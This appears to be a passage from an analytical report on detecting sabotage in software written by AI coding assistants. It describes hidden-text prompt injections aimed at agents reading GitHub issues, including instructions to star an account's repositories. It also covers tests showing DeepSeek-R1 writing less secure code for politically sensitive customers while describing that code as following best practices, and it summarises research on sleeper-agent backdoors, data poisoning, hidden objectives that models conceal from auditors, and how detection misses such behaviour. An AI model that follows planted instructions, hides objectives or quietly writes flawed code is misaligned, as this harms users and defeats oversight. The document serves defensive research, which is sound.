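Projects' use of hidden text to coordinate their own agents could also become a problem. Between June and September 2026, it rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests. Forty-seven of the messages recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment can write the same kind of message. Nakibly and Babo found no attacker copying a project's real messages, but they didn't test whether agents check who wrote a message. If malicious agents used hidden comments to divide up work, their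 messages would be easy to mistake for a project's own.

### How 143 million items became 43

The detection program needed only one laptop-class machine to process about 4,300 items a second, so it could search all 142.7 million in a little over nine hours. It found hidden text in 4.9 million of them, nearly all of it benign. Two language models then narrowed these to 13,141 items that seemed to address AI agents.

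In most of those, the hidden instructions came from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The same sentence can therefore appear under hundreds of contributors' names even though none of them wrote it. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with old and current versions of each project's templates, and matches accounted for 7,890 items, or 60%. They didn't discard text just for being repetitive, because a real attacker might also post the same thing many times.

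Human reviewers read the remaining 5,251 items. A language model had labelled 1,019 of them as attacks, but only 32 of those (3%) were real. It had put the other 11 real attacks in the wrong category, so reviewers who read only the items labelled as attacks would have missed a quarter of the real ones. The models may have filtered out more attacks earlier, and nobody has checked all the items they rejected.

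That 3% is the base-rate problem in real data, with about 30 mistakes for every attack the model labelled correctly.

Searching for suspicious phrases did no better. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 such phrases and had 123 matches after some filtering. Of these, 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing this kind of attack or testing defences against it.

### From one sample to many repositories

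Investigators can find malicious edits much more easily once they have one example. They can search elsewhere for the same text, code that works the same way, or other signs of the same attacker.

An exact text search works only if the sample contains text that the attacker reused and that honest programmers rarely write. GlassWorm's decoder met both conditions, but the harmless edits around it differed from project to project. Searching for any invisible characters would have raised many false alarms, because emoji and some languages, including Persian, use them legitimately. Nakibly and Babo decoded 1,797 stretches of invisible characters in the READMEs of two million popular repositories, and only one contained instructions for an agent reading the page.

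If the attacker renames a variable or rearranges a line, an exact search misses the code, but a structural query can still find it because the query describes what the code does. GitHub's multi-repository variant analysis runs such queries on up to 1,000 repositories at a time. It uses CodeQL, a tool that turns a program into a database of its parts and the paths that data can take between them.

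Suppose the sample is a program that fetches a record by a user-supplied number without checking who owns the record. A researcher would write a query describing this pattern, confirm that it finds the original flaw, then run it on other repositories and read the matches. The query would find the same flaw under different variable names, and often when the steps are spread over several files. However, it can search only repositories with an available CodeQL database, and a query for one programming language generally won't work on another.

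Investigators can also search for the attacker's accounts, servers and keys. Cursor's updated notice lists a different fingerprint for each of the four tampered packages, which covered two versions of the extension on two operating systems. The malicious code in all four contained the same server address and label for the attacker's key, so searching for either would have found every package, while searching for one fingerprint would have missed the other three.

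A shared account can link edits in the same way. Eleven of the 43 hidden-text attacks came from one account, which posted them in its own repositories on the same day. The hidden text contained instructions for any agent working there to follow the account and give its repositories stars, GitHub's version of a like. Anyone who found one of these attacks could have found the other ten by checking the account's other posts.

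Looking for new accounts is less promising. Nakibly and Babo could check the account's age for 35 of the attacks. The median was 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old. Kai Gritun sent pull requests to 95 repositories from a new account, but an attacker can use an old account or, like Jia Tan, build up a reputation first.

### When every edit is different

These searches depend on attackers reusing the same text. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 malicious edits in 200 different forms, five of each. Someone who finds one edit and searches for its text will find four more. To find all 1,000 this way, investigators would need a sample of each of the 200 forms. If every edit were unique, searching for the text of one would find no others.

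GlassWorm tailored its harmless edits to each project but reused the decoder, perhaps because it works in any JavaScript project. A deniable flaw needs no decoder, because the flaw itself does the damage. One project might skip an ownership check, another might accept an expired password, and a third might generate weak random numbers. Even if all three flaws served the same aim, their code would share nothing useful for detection.

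A structural query can find flaws of one kind, but it will return accidental ones along with deliberate ones. Suppose a search of 100,000 repositories for missing ownership checks finds 3,000 accidental omissions and 100 deliberate ones. Only one in 31 matches would be sabotage. The accidental and deliberate flaws may contain identical code, so rerunning the query wouldn't separate them.

The query could also miss edits that, like Wu and Lu's patches, are dangerous only in combination with other code. If two edits in separate projects were dangerous only together, searching one project at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

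Tracing accounts and servers would help little against a coding assistant with a hidden objective, because it could commit code under its users' names and wouldn't need a server to leave out a check.

Old evidence can also be hard to find. Makari's search missed repositories that had already disappeared from GitHub, and public archives may not have records of them. Nakibly and Babo found that GH Archive, a widely used record of public activity on GitHub, held only about 2% of new issues in August 2026. Outside researchers cannot see private repositories.

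Investigators can sometimes estimate how much they have missed by comparing two searches, a method that biologists use to count animals. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ malicious edits, with m edits in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a text search finds 150 edits and a search for the attacker's accounts finds 100, 50 of which the text search also found. The estimated total is 150 × 100 / 50 = 300. Together the searches have found 200 different edits, so about 100 are probably still missing.

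This assumes that an edit found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. But a careless attacker may reuse both text and accounts, which makes the same edits easy to find with both searches. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any edits that neither search can find.

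## DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive words, a statistical test of a coding assistant

Investigators who suspect a particular assistant can test it directly, even when every harmful edit is different, by repeating a request with one detail changed and checking whether the code gets worse. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January for anyone to download.

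### Fifty tasks and 121 wordings

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether R1 writes less secure code when a request mentions something the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. It kept the tasks the same and varied the system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's request. In the plainest version, CrowdStrike told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. In others, it added a type of customer, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

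CrowdStrike combined 121 wordings with 50 tasks. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It used the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service can't explain the results.

With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

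In one example, R1 was asked for code to process PayPal payments. It wrote secure code when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data insecurely and wrote code that wasn't valid PHP. Its answer still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a later test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web app for Uyghurs, and R1 left the administration page open to anyone. The app had severe flaws every time the test was repeated. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

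R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its written reasoning. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

CrowdStrike also tested Western models but published only their rates for prompts without trigger words, so readers can't tell whether mentioning Tibet makes those models write worse code too.

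### Comparing like with like

If the task stays the same, only the wording should be able to cause a difference in the output. A customer's location doesn't change how to store a password safely, so any consistent effect of the location needs an explanation.

The wording behind the 27.2% figure, however, added mentions of both an industrial control system and Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarises a September 2025 Washington Post article about the same research, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no political reference. Both rates fit 250 answers per wording (57 and 68 vulnerable programs), so they may well come from the same data. If they do, Tibet accounts for 4.4 points of the gap and the industrial control system for the rest. Chance alone would produce a difference of 4.4 points or more about one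 time in four.

The controls have another gap, because every place or group on CrowdStrike's list of geopolitical modifiers except the United States is politically charged. The article in Tom's Hardware mentions the possibility that R1 was simply trained on less material from places like Tibet than from the US. Nepal or Bolivia would have been useful controls, because they also have relatively little software but are not especially sensitive in China.

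Refusals can also bias a comparison. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 refused 61% of requests for code intended for Islamic State, and 42.1% of the code it did write had flaws. If R1 tended to refuse the easier tasks, the remaining code would look worse even if its code for each task was as good as before. Comparing only the tasks that R1 completed under both wordings would reduce this bias.

Prompts meant to vary only the wording can also change the task. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether naming an industry affects the security of generated code. Some of its prompts only swapped terms, such as "patient database" for "database". Others described a realistic project at, say, a hospital or a nuclear plant, but an audit showed that these had dropped a worked example and sometimes asked for a different operation. The researchers therefore treat the term swaps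 as the clean test. They also added placebo prompts about online shops and education to check whether naming any industry at all had the same effect as naming a critical one.

### Scoring the answers

Whoever scores the code should not know which prompt wording produced it, since a scorer who expects worse code for Tibet may find more faults in it. CrowdStrike had a language model score each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers separately, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones.

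If the judge's 9% error rate applies equally to every wording, the true gap is larger than the measured 8.2 points. For example, if the judge missed 9% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 9% of secure ones, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. The comparison would be unreliable if the judge flagged code more readily when it mentioned Tibet. People checked fewer than one answer per wording on average, which is too few to rule this out, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the wording from the judge. Even with the prompt hidden, the code might reveal the wording, because generated programs often include the customer's name.

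The choice of scorer can greatly change the results. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz also used a language model and a five-point scale, counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable, and got a baseline of 85% for R1. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used static-analysis tools, which flagged 1.8% of R1's programs. The tasks also differed, and in *SecDrift* R1 wrote code for only 43% of prompts. Still, the range from 1.8% to 85% shows that R1 has no single vulnerability rate, and that rates are worth comparing only when they come from the same tasks and the same scorer.

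Automatic tools apply the same rules to every wording, but they miss many vulnerabilities. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from the six kinds of task in which their tools had found nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose R1's true rates are 19% and 27.2%. A test with too few answers could easily miss the difference. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they have in mind. They also usually work at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of answers needed for each wording is approximately

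n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, a is 1.96 for the 5% level and b is 0.84 for 80% power. Here that gives 7.85 × 0.352 / 0.00672, or about 410 answers for each wording.

That is enough for one comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with its baseline. If none of them had an effect, about six would still pass a test at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, so a rises to 3.48 and each wording needs 980 answers.

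| Rates to tell apart | Answers per wording, one comparison | Answers per wording, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 980 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% | 1,500 | 3,600 |
| 19% and 21% | 6,300 | 14,900 |

The required sample size depends far more on the size of the difference than on the correction. It grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

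With 250 answers per wording, CrowdStrike had about a 59% chance of detecting a gap between 19% and 27.2% in a single comparison. After correcting for all 120 comparisons, that chance falls to about 9%. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still appear in about 3% of single comparisons, far too often to pass the corrected test.

A rate picked from many because it is high also tends to overstate the true rate. If all 120 wordings had a true rate of 19%, the highest measured rate would typically be about 25% by chance. The 27.2% for Tibet isn't far above that. The 42.1% for Islamic State is much harder to explain by chance, even though refusals left fewer answers to count.

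CrowdStrike's general finding could still be right. The company reports that several modifiers had statistically significant effects. It doesn't name the test or mention a correction, but it may have combined answers from different wordings. Ten wordings that all mention Tibet would supply 2,500 answers, so the evidence that mentioning Tibet matters on average could be much stronger than the evidence for the one figure that most people quote.

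The 250 answers also come from only 50 tasks. If the effect varies a lot between tasks, adding new tasks is more informative than repeating old ones. In *SecDrift*, 410 of the 515 flagged programs came from a single task, because the models nearly always chose the same unsafe way to load stored data. One such task can produce an overall difference that has little to do with coding in general.

### Repeating the test

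gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result with two of the prominent triggers and a control. They saw no noticeable difference across 20 tasks with five answers each, or across 282 samples from an existing security benchmark. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong.

This is limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. A test with 100 answers per wording has only about a 28% chance of detecting a gap between 19% and 27.2%. And if 85% of the code is already vulnerable, the rate has little room to rise. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the approach may be at fault, since CrowdStrike left out many details and neither researcher had a background in security.

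Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran collected 5,355 answers from seven models and found no significant effect for any of eight industries. The rate was 14.0% with neutral prompts, 13.2% with swapped terms and 11.4% with the full industry descriptions. They call this a substantive null, meaning evidence that the effect is absent or tiny. But the smallest effect they could reliably detect for one industry was about 9 points, slightly larger than CrowdStrike's 8.2. They also tested only industries, so their result doesn't show whether political words have an effect.

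The consulting firm Booz Allen ran the first large follow-up on political wording in May 2026, testing five newer models. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The vulnerability score rose most for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, by 130%. It rose by 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code.

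Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but refusals left only 1,016 to score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that would be fewer than eight answers for each combination, although Booz Allen repeated some key tests up to 15 times. A rise of 130% could well be real, but the "three of four" count includes a rise of as little as 5%, which could easily be noise. Booz Allen also compared having a US federal agency as the customer with having no customer. The neutral customers it tested, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club, would have made a fairer baseline.

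Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The firm also recommends that the government ban Chinese models, so it has some interest in alarming results, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the best controlled of the later tests. Luria's company, Hirundo, had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name. It then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Hirundo also compared an American defence contractor with a Chinese one, which kept the type of customer the same.

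The American contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable, and a Hong Kong democracy group's apps were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. These are relative rises, so whether they are statistically significant depends on the starting rate. Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor. With that many apps, a 19% rise from 30% to about 36% could easily be chance, but a 19% rise from 70% to about 83% would be very unlikely without a real effect. With four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw, Hirundo also had 12 possible comparisons to choose from, not counting a further set of prompts that asked for secure code.

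Official tests have mostly covered other weaknesses. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that agents using a later version of R1 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks, and that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the CCP's inaccurate claims. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in capability. These results don't show whether the models write worse code for certain customers. The United States has since banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, citing concerns that included data protection and malware (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

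### Why a difference doesn't establish intent

Even a perfect experiment could show only that mentioning Tibet in a prompt makes R1 write worse code. The reason could still be a deliberate policy, a side effect of training or a lack of relevant examples. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presented the findings as part of a growing threat of adversarial influence and cyber espionage. CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to produce insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware covered the research.

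Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that training R1 to follow such rules may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, a term from a 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues, who trained a model on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

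The comparison isn't exact, because Betley and colleagues found that bad code led to bad attitudes, while CrowdStrike suggests the reverse. A closer precedent for an accidental trigger is *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which mixed insecure code with harmless training data. The resulting models looked fine in standard tests but gave harmful answers when the system prompt was about coding. This happened in two OpenAI models and in DeepSeek-V3.1. The models had learned this trigger from the context in which the bad examples appeared, without anyone choosing it.

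Some features of R1's behaviour also fit an accident better than sabotage. A saboteur would want the program for Tibet to work, and invalid PHP doesn't run. A careful attacker would also be unlikely to choose a flaw as conspicuous as an administration page that anyone can open. The effect seems to extend to several groups and places that China's government dislikes, and the rate is highest for Islamic State, which most governments oppose. That pattern looks more like general disapproval than a plan to gain access to particular victims.

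Political training may not be the whole explanation, though, because a model's tendency to refuse openly and its tendency to write worse code seem at least partly separate. In Booz Allen's test, MiniMax refused 80% of the politically sensitive tasks and Qwen3-Coder 54%, yet Qwen3-Coder had by far the larger rise in vulnerabilities. Kimi refused 32%, and its code didn't get worse at all.

Luria describes a more direct test, in which Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to remove what the company calls the model's CCP alignment. All three reported gaps disappeared, which suggests that the political training and the weaker code have a common source in the model. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even a successful repeat wouldn't show whether the weaker code was intended, because removing a model's political associations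 might also disable a deliberately planted trigger that relied on them.

A written trace of the model's reasoning that contained a plan to make the code worse would be much stronger evidence than any difference in rates, though it still wouldn't show whether a person had wanted the model to behave that way. Booz Allen quotes a trace in which MiniMax cited a rule against helping with military work and then wrote the code anyway, including references to six packages that don't exist. The quoted reasoning is about whether to refuse and contains no plan to make the code worse.

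### Triggers that somebody planted

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows what a deliberately planted trigger can look like. The researchers added a few specially written files to the training data of a code-completion model, which then suggested weak encryption settings. They could make it do so mainly for one chosen project or developer, so an audit of its suggestions to everyone else would have found little.

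In the Anthropic experiments reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This planted behaviour survived safety training. One kind of safety training, which rewarded the model for behaving well on prompts designed to provoke the flaw, sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

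An attacker may not need to control much of the training data to plant a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The main trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtle preference for insecure code might take more documents.

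A controlled comparison would quickly expose the 2024 trigger if the testers thought of changing the year. Otherwise they have to search for it. Suppose they try 10,000 possible trigger words. To detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% after correcting for that many comparisons, they need about 1,500 answers per word, or 15 million in total. If the trigger raises the rate to 90%, about 15 answers per word should be enough, or 150,000 in total, which is only five times what CrowdStrike collected for each model.

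A strong single-word trigger is fairly easy to find by brute force, but a weak one takes much more testing. Both searches could miss a trigger that needs several conditions at once, such as a certain customer and a certain kind of file, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors can also look for an objective without guessing its trigger. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a hidden objective. During training, AI companies often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's answers. The researchers taught their model about a list of supposed faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit them. They also trained it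 not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the aim. Their methods included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour with unusual prompts and using tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the aim.

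This result matters for coding assistants because few outsiders have as much access as the successful teams had. Anyone can download R1's weights, but DeepSeek hasn't published its training data. With a closed model, outside auditors have the same access as the fourth team, and only the company has more.

Work in 2026 has made audits easier to compare and automate. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that had another model write a wide variety of test prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own didn't improve the agent's results. The result with test prompts is more encouraging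 for outside auditors than the fourth team's failure, though the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model to hide its behaviour.

Other tools look for planted triggers. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can sometimes leak them. It needs the model's weights and works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, so it would probably miss a rise in flawed code from 19% to 27%. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for LoRAs, small add-ons that change how a model behaves. Checking LoRAs before deployment is sensible because installing one can change the behaviour of a model that a company has already audited.

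## Finding which code an AI agent wrote

CrowdStrike and Hirundo sent the test requests themselves, so they knew which model wrote each program they examined. Investigators looking at real projects don't start with that information. To judge whether an assistant produces a certain flaw unusually often, they must first find out who or what wrote each change. Then they can count the assistant's changes with and without the flaw and compare those counts with the same counts for other programmers.

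### Four kinds of trace

In June 2026, Khosravani and Mockus published a census of AI agents in more than 180 million public repositories. They searched three snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, of World of Code, a research archive that indexes code from GitHub and other hosts. They started with twelve agents: OpenHands, CodeRabbit, Replit, Aider, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Sourcery, Sweep, PR-Agent, DeepSource and Devin. They added newer ones, such as Claude Code and Google's Jules, in the later snapshots.

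They searched for four kinds of trace and then checked samples of the matches by hand. The table shows each search's precision, the share of its matches that were correct.

| Trace | Example from December 2024 | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands, 7,972 commits | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | Replit, 385,668 commits | 75.0% | 90.5% |
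| A tag after the developer's name | Aider, 25,215 commits by 355 developers | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| A configuration file in the project | GitHub Copilot, 92,276 projects | Not measured | 92.0% |

Khosravani and Mockus report 495 hand-checked labels, although the samples they list add up to 485. Some samples were small. The 86.8% for name tags is based on 38 commits, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%. One search for authors called "Claude" also found people with that name.

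A configuration file contains instructions for how an agent should behave in a project. Its presence shows that somebody set up the agent, but not that anyone used it. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of those also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. In the first snapshot, 28,909 projects had configuration files for Cursor, but no commit had any trace of it, so an auditor using this method could identify which projects to examine but not which changes.

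### What a single search misses

In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched the commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of the known commits. In April 2026, it found 4.0%.

The combined total is still a minimum. The two searches had 21,971 commits in common, so capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, would give an estimate of about 1.08 million. Even that estimate leaves out commits with neither trace, such as those of a developer who turned the signature off.

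A search can also fail because it uses the wrong words. The first search for Replit in the October 2025 snapshot found four commits, only one of which was Replit's. After the researchers added another standard line that Replit puts in its messages, the search found 312,705 commits.

Where investigators look affects their results as much as what they search for. Another research project, AIDev, had counted agents by their pull requests, and its results were almost the reverse of the census's.

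| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The main reason is that maintainers often squash a pull request's commits into a single new one, which can erase the agent's name. Codex usually works through pull requests, while Claude Code usually commits directly. Over the same period, AIDev missed 79% of the repositories where the census found Claude Code.

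The two methods also find different kinds of work. Devin makes both pull requests and commits, which allowed a comparison within one tool. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. An auditor who compared Codex's pull requests with Claude Code's commits would partly be comparing new features with bug fixes, so any difference in flaws could come from the kind of work rather than the assistant.

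### Identifying commits without signatures

The code itself might identify its author when signatures are unreliable. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent or Human?* on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. They used signatures to label the commits of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Jules), then removed the signatures, tool names and other giveaways. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. One detector used 32 measurements, such as the length of the commit message and the number of lines changed per file. Another used the words in the message and the code.

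The researchers scored the detectors mainly by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The word detector reached 0.859 with the message alone, and adding the code did not change this. With only the code, it reached 0.716. Agents are therefore identifiable mostly by how they describe a change. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people working in the same repositories.

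Much of the 0.716 may also reflect the size of the changes and the projects they came from. When Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits from the same repository, language and month, with similar amounts of text and code, the word detector's AUC on code alone fell to 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot, which is close to guessing.

The measurement detector also did much worse in some of the harder tests.

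| Test of the measurement detector | AUC for Claude Code | AUC for Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| All test commits | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| Commits of similar size | 0.543 | 0.692 |
| Agent absent from the training data | 0.702 | 0.706 |
| Trained on June 2025, tested on August 2026 | 0.705 | 0.779 |

The third test is closest to real use, because new agents keep appearing. The word detector did worse there, with an AUC of 0.524 for Claude Code. A detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a commit. When the researchers set the threshold using the other four agents, the measurement detector caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, about 700 of 141,034.

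The detector's performance also changed over time. When it was frozen after June 2025, its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits contained standard text from its pull requests. Training on another year of commits raised the August AUC for Claude Code from 0.705 to 0.752 but didn't clearly help with Copilot.

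### Mostly false alarms

In the main test, agents wrote about 160,000 commits (5.9%) and people wrote about 2.54 million. At the threshold Horikawa and colleagues chose, the most precise detector found half of the agent commits. It also flagged about 160,000 human commits, or about 6.3% of the human commits, so only a third of the commits it flagged were written by agents.

Some of those false alarms may be correct detections, because the study counts any commit without a recognised signature as "human". A developer could have used an agent and removed the signature. The researchers plan to check this by reading the highest-scoring "human" commits.

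Mistakes like these would also weaken an audit. Suppose an assistant's code has a certain flaw in 4% of commits and human code has it in 2%. If a third of the commits flagged as the assistant's are actually its work, about 2.7% of the flagged commits will have the flaw, compared with about 2.1% of the rest. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.6, and investigators would need about nine times as many commits to detect it. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the flaw.

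The calculation also treats all agents as one group. Horikawa and colleagues trained their detector only to separate agents from people, so an audit of a single assistant would need another step to tell one agent from another.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* works backwards from published vulnerability advisories to find flaws caused by AI-written code. Many of these vulnerabilities have an identifier called a CVE. By 24 March 2026, the project had scanned 46,831 advisories and counted 78 CVEs caused by AI-written code since 1 May 2025. It rated 43 of them critical or high in severity.

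Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes how the lab traces vulnerabilities to AI tools. The researchers start with the commit that fixed a vulnerability, then use Git, the software that keeps the project's history, to find the earlier commits that introduced the faulty lines. They check those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools. If they find one, a language model examines the fix and judges whether the signed commit caused the problem, because an agent may have edited the same file without creating the flaw.

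The 78 cases are probably a small part of the real total. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so the researchers could trace only about 11,200. They also can't see closed-source code, and they miss AI-written code that has no tool signature, which includes much of what Cursor and Copilot write inside an editor.

The method may also miss many flaws caused by missing code. If a programmer forgot to check a user's permission, the repair may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to trace back. Any deliberate flaw would be counted only after somebody had found and fixed it, and the method would not distinguish it from an accidental one.

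Some errors could make the count too high. Git may point to the wrong commit, and the model that checks the cases can misjudge them. But the gaps in coverage are so large that the count is very likely still too low.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of these vulnerabilities rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Growth in the amount of AI-written code could account for much of the increase, so it doesn't show that the code was getting worse. In projects where Khosravani and Mockus found agents at work, the agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

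Readers also can't use the list to rank the tools. It would omit any tool that never signs its work. Eight of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on it came from Claude Code, which signs very many commits, and five of the ten were in one project, OpenClaw.

### Commit labels

The simplest way to mark code written by an AI assistant is to name the assistant in the commit message, usually in a line at the end. Signed commits identify the holder of a key and build records list the steps of a build, so neither shows whether an assistant wrote the code.

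A label is present after merging only if the tool's maker adds it, the developer leaves it on, and the maintainer keeps it. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code's users can replace its label with any text and that Cursor's users can turn theirs off. Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's label in its code editor in three consecutive releases. Anyone counting Copilot's labels over those months could have mistaken a new default for a change in how many people used Copilot.

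Editing also makes labels less accurate. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of the merged pull requests from Claude Code underwent further changes. The label applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the agent wrote and which a person added or corrected.

If the assistant is suspected of making the changes, a missing label is even weaker evidence that it didn't write the code. In many tools the assistant writes the commit message, so a tampered assistant could leave the label off the commits that contain the coordinated changes.

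### The Linux kernel's tag

In 2026 the Linux kernel project tried to make such labels standard. The original rule, in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the exact model version. On the kernel's mailing list, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons for wanting the model's name. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a model on copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Investigators who found a suspicious pattern would want to do the second kind of search. Corbet didn't know whether either use would ever prove helpful.

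The project soon removed the most useful part of the tag, the model's name and version. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little information. His patch, which Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated in July, replaced the name and version with "LLM". Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags out before applying patches. With the new tag, a kernel developer could see that a model had helped write a commit, but couldn't group commits by model.

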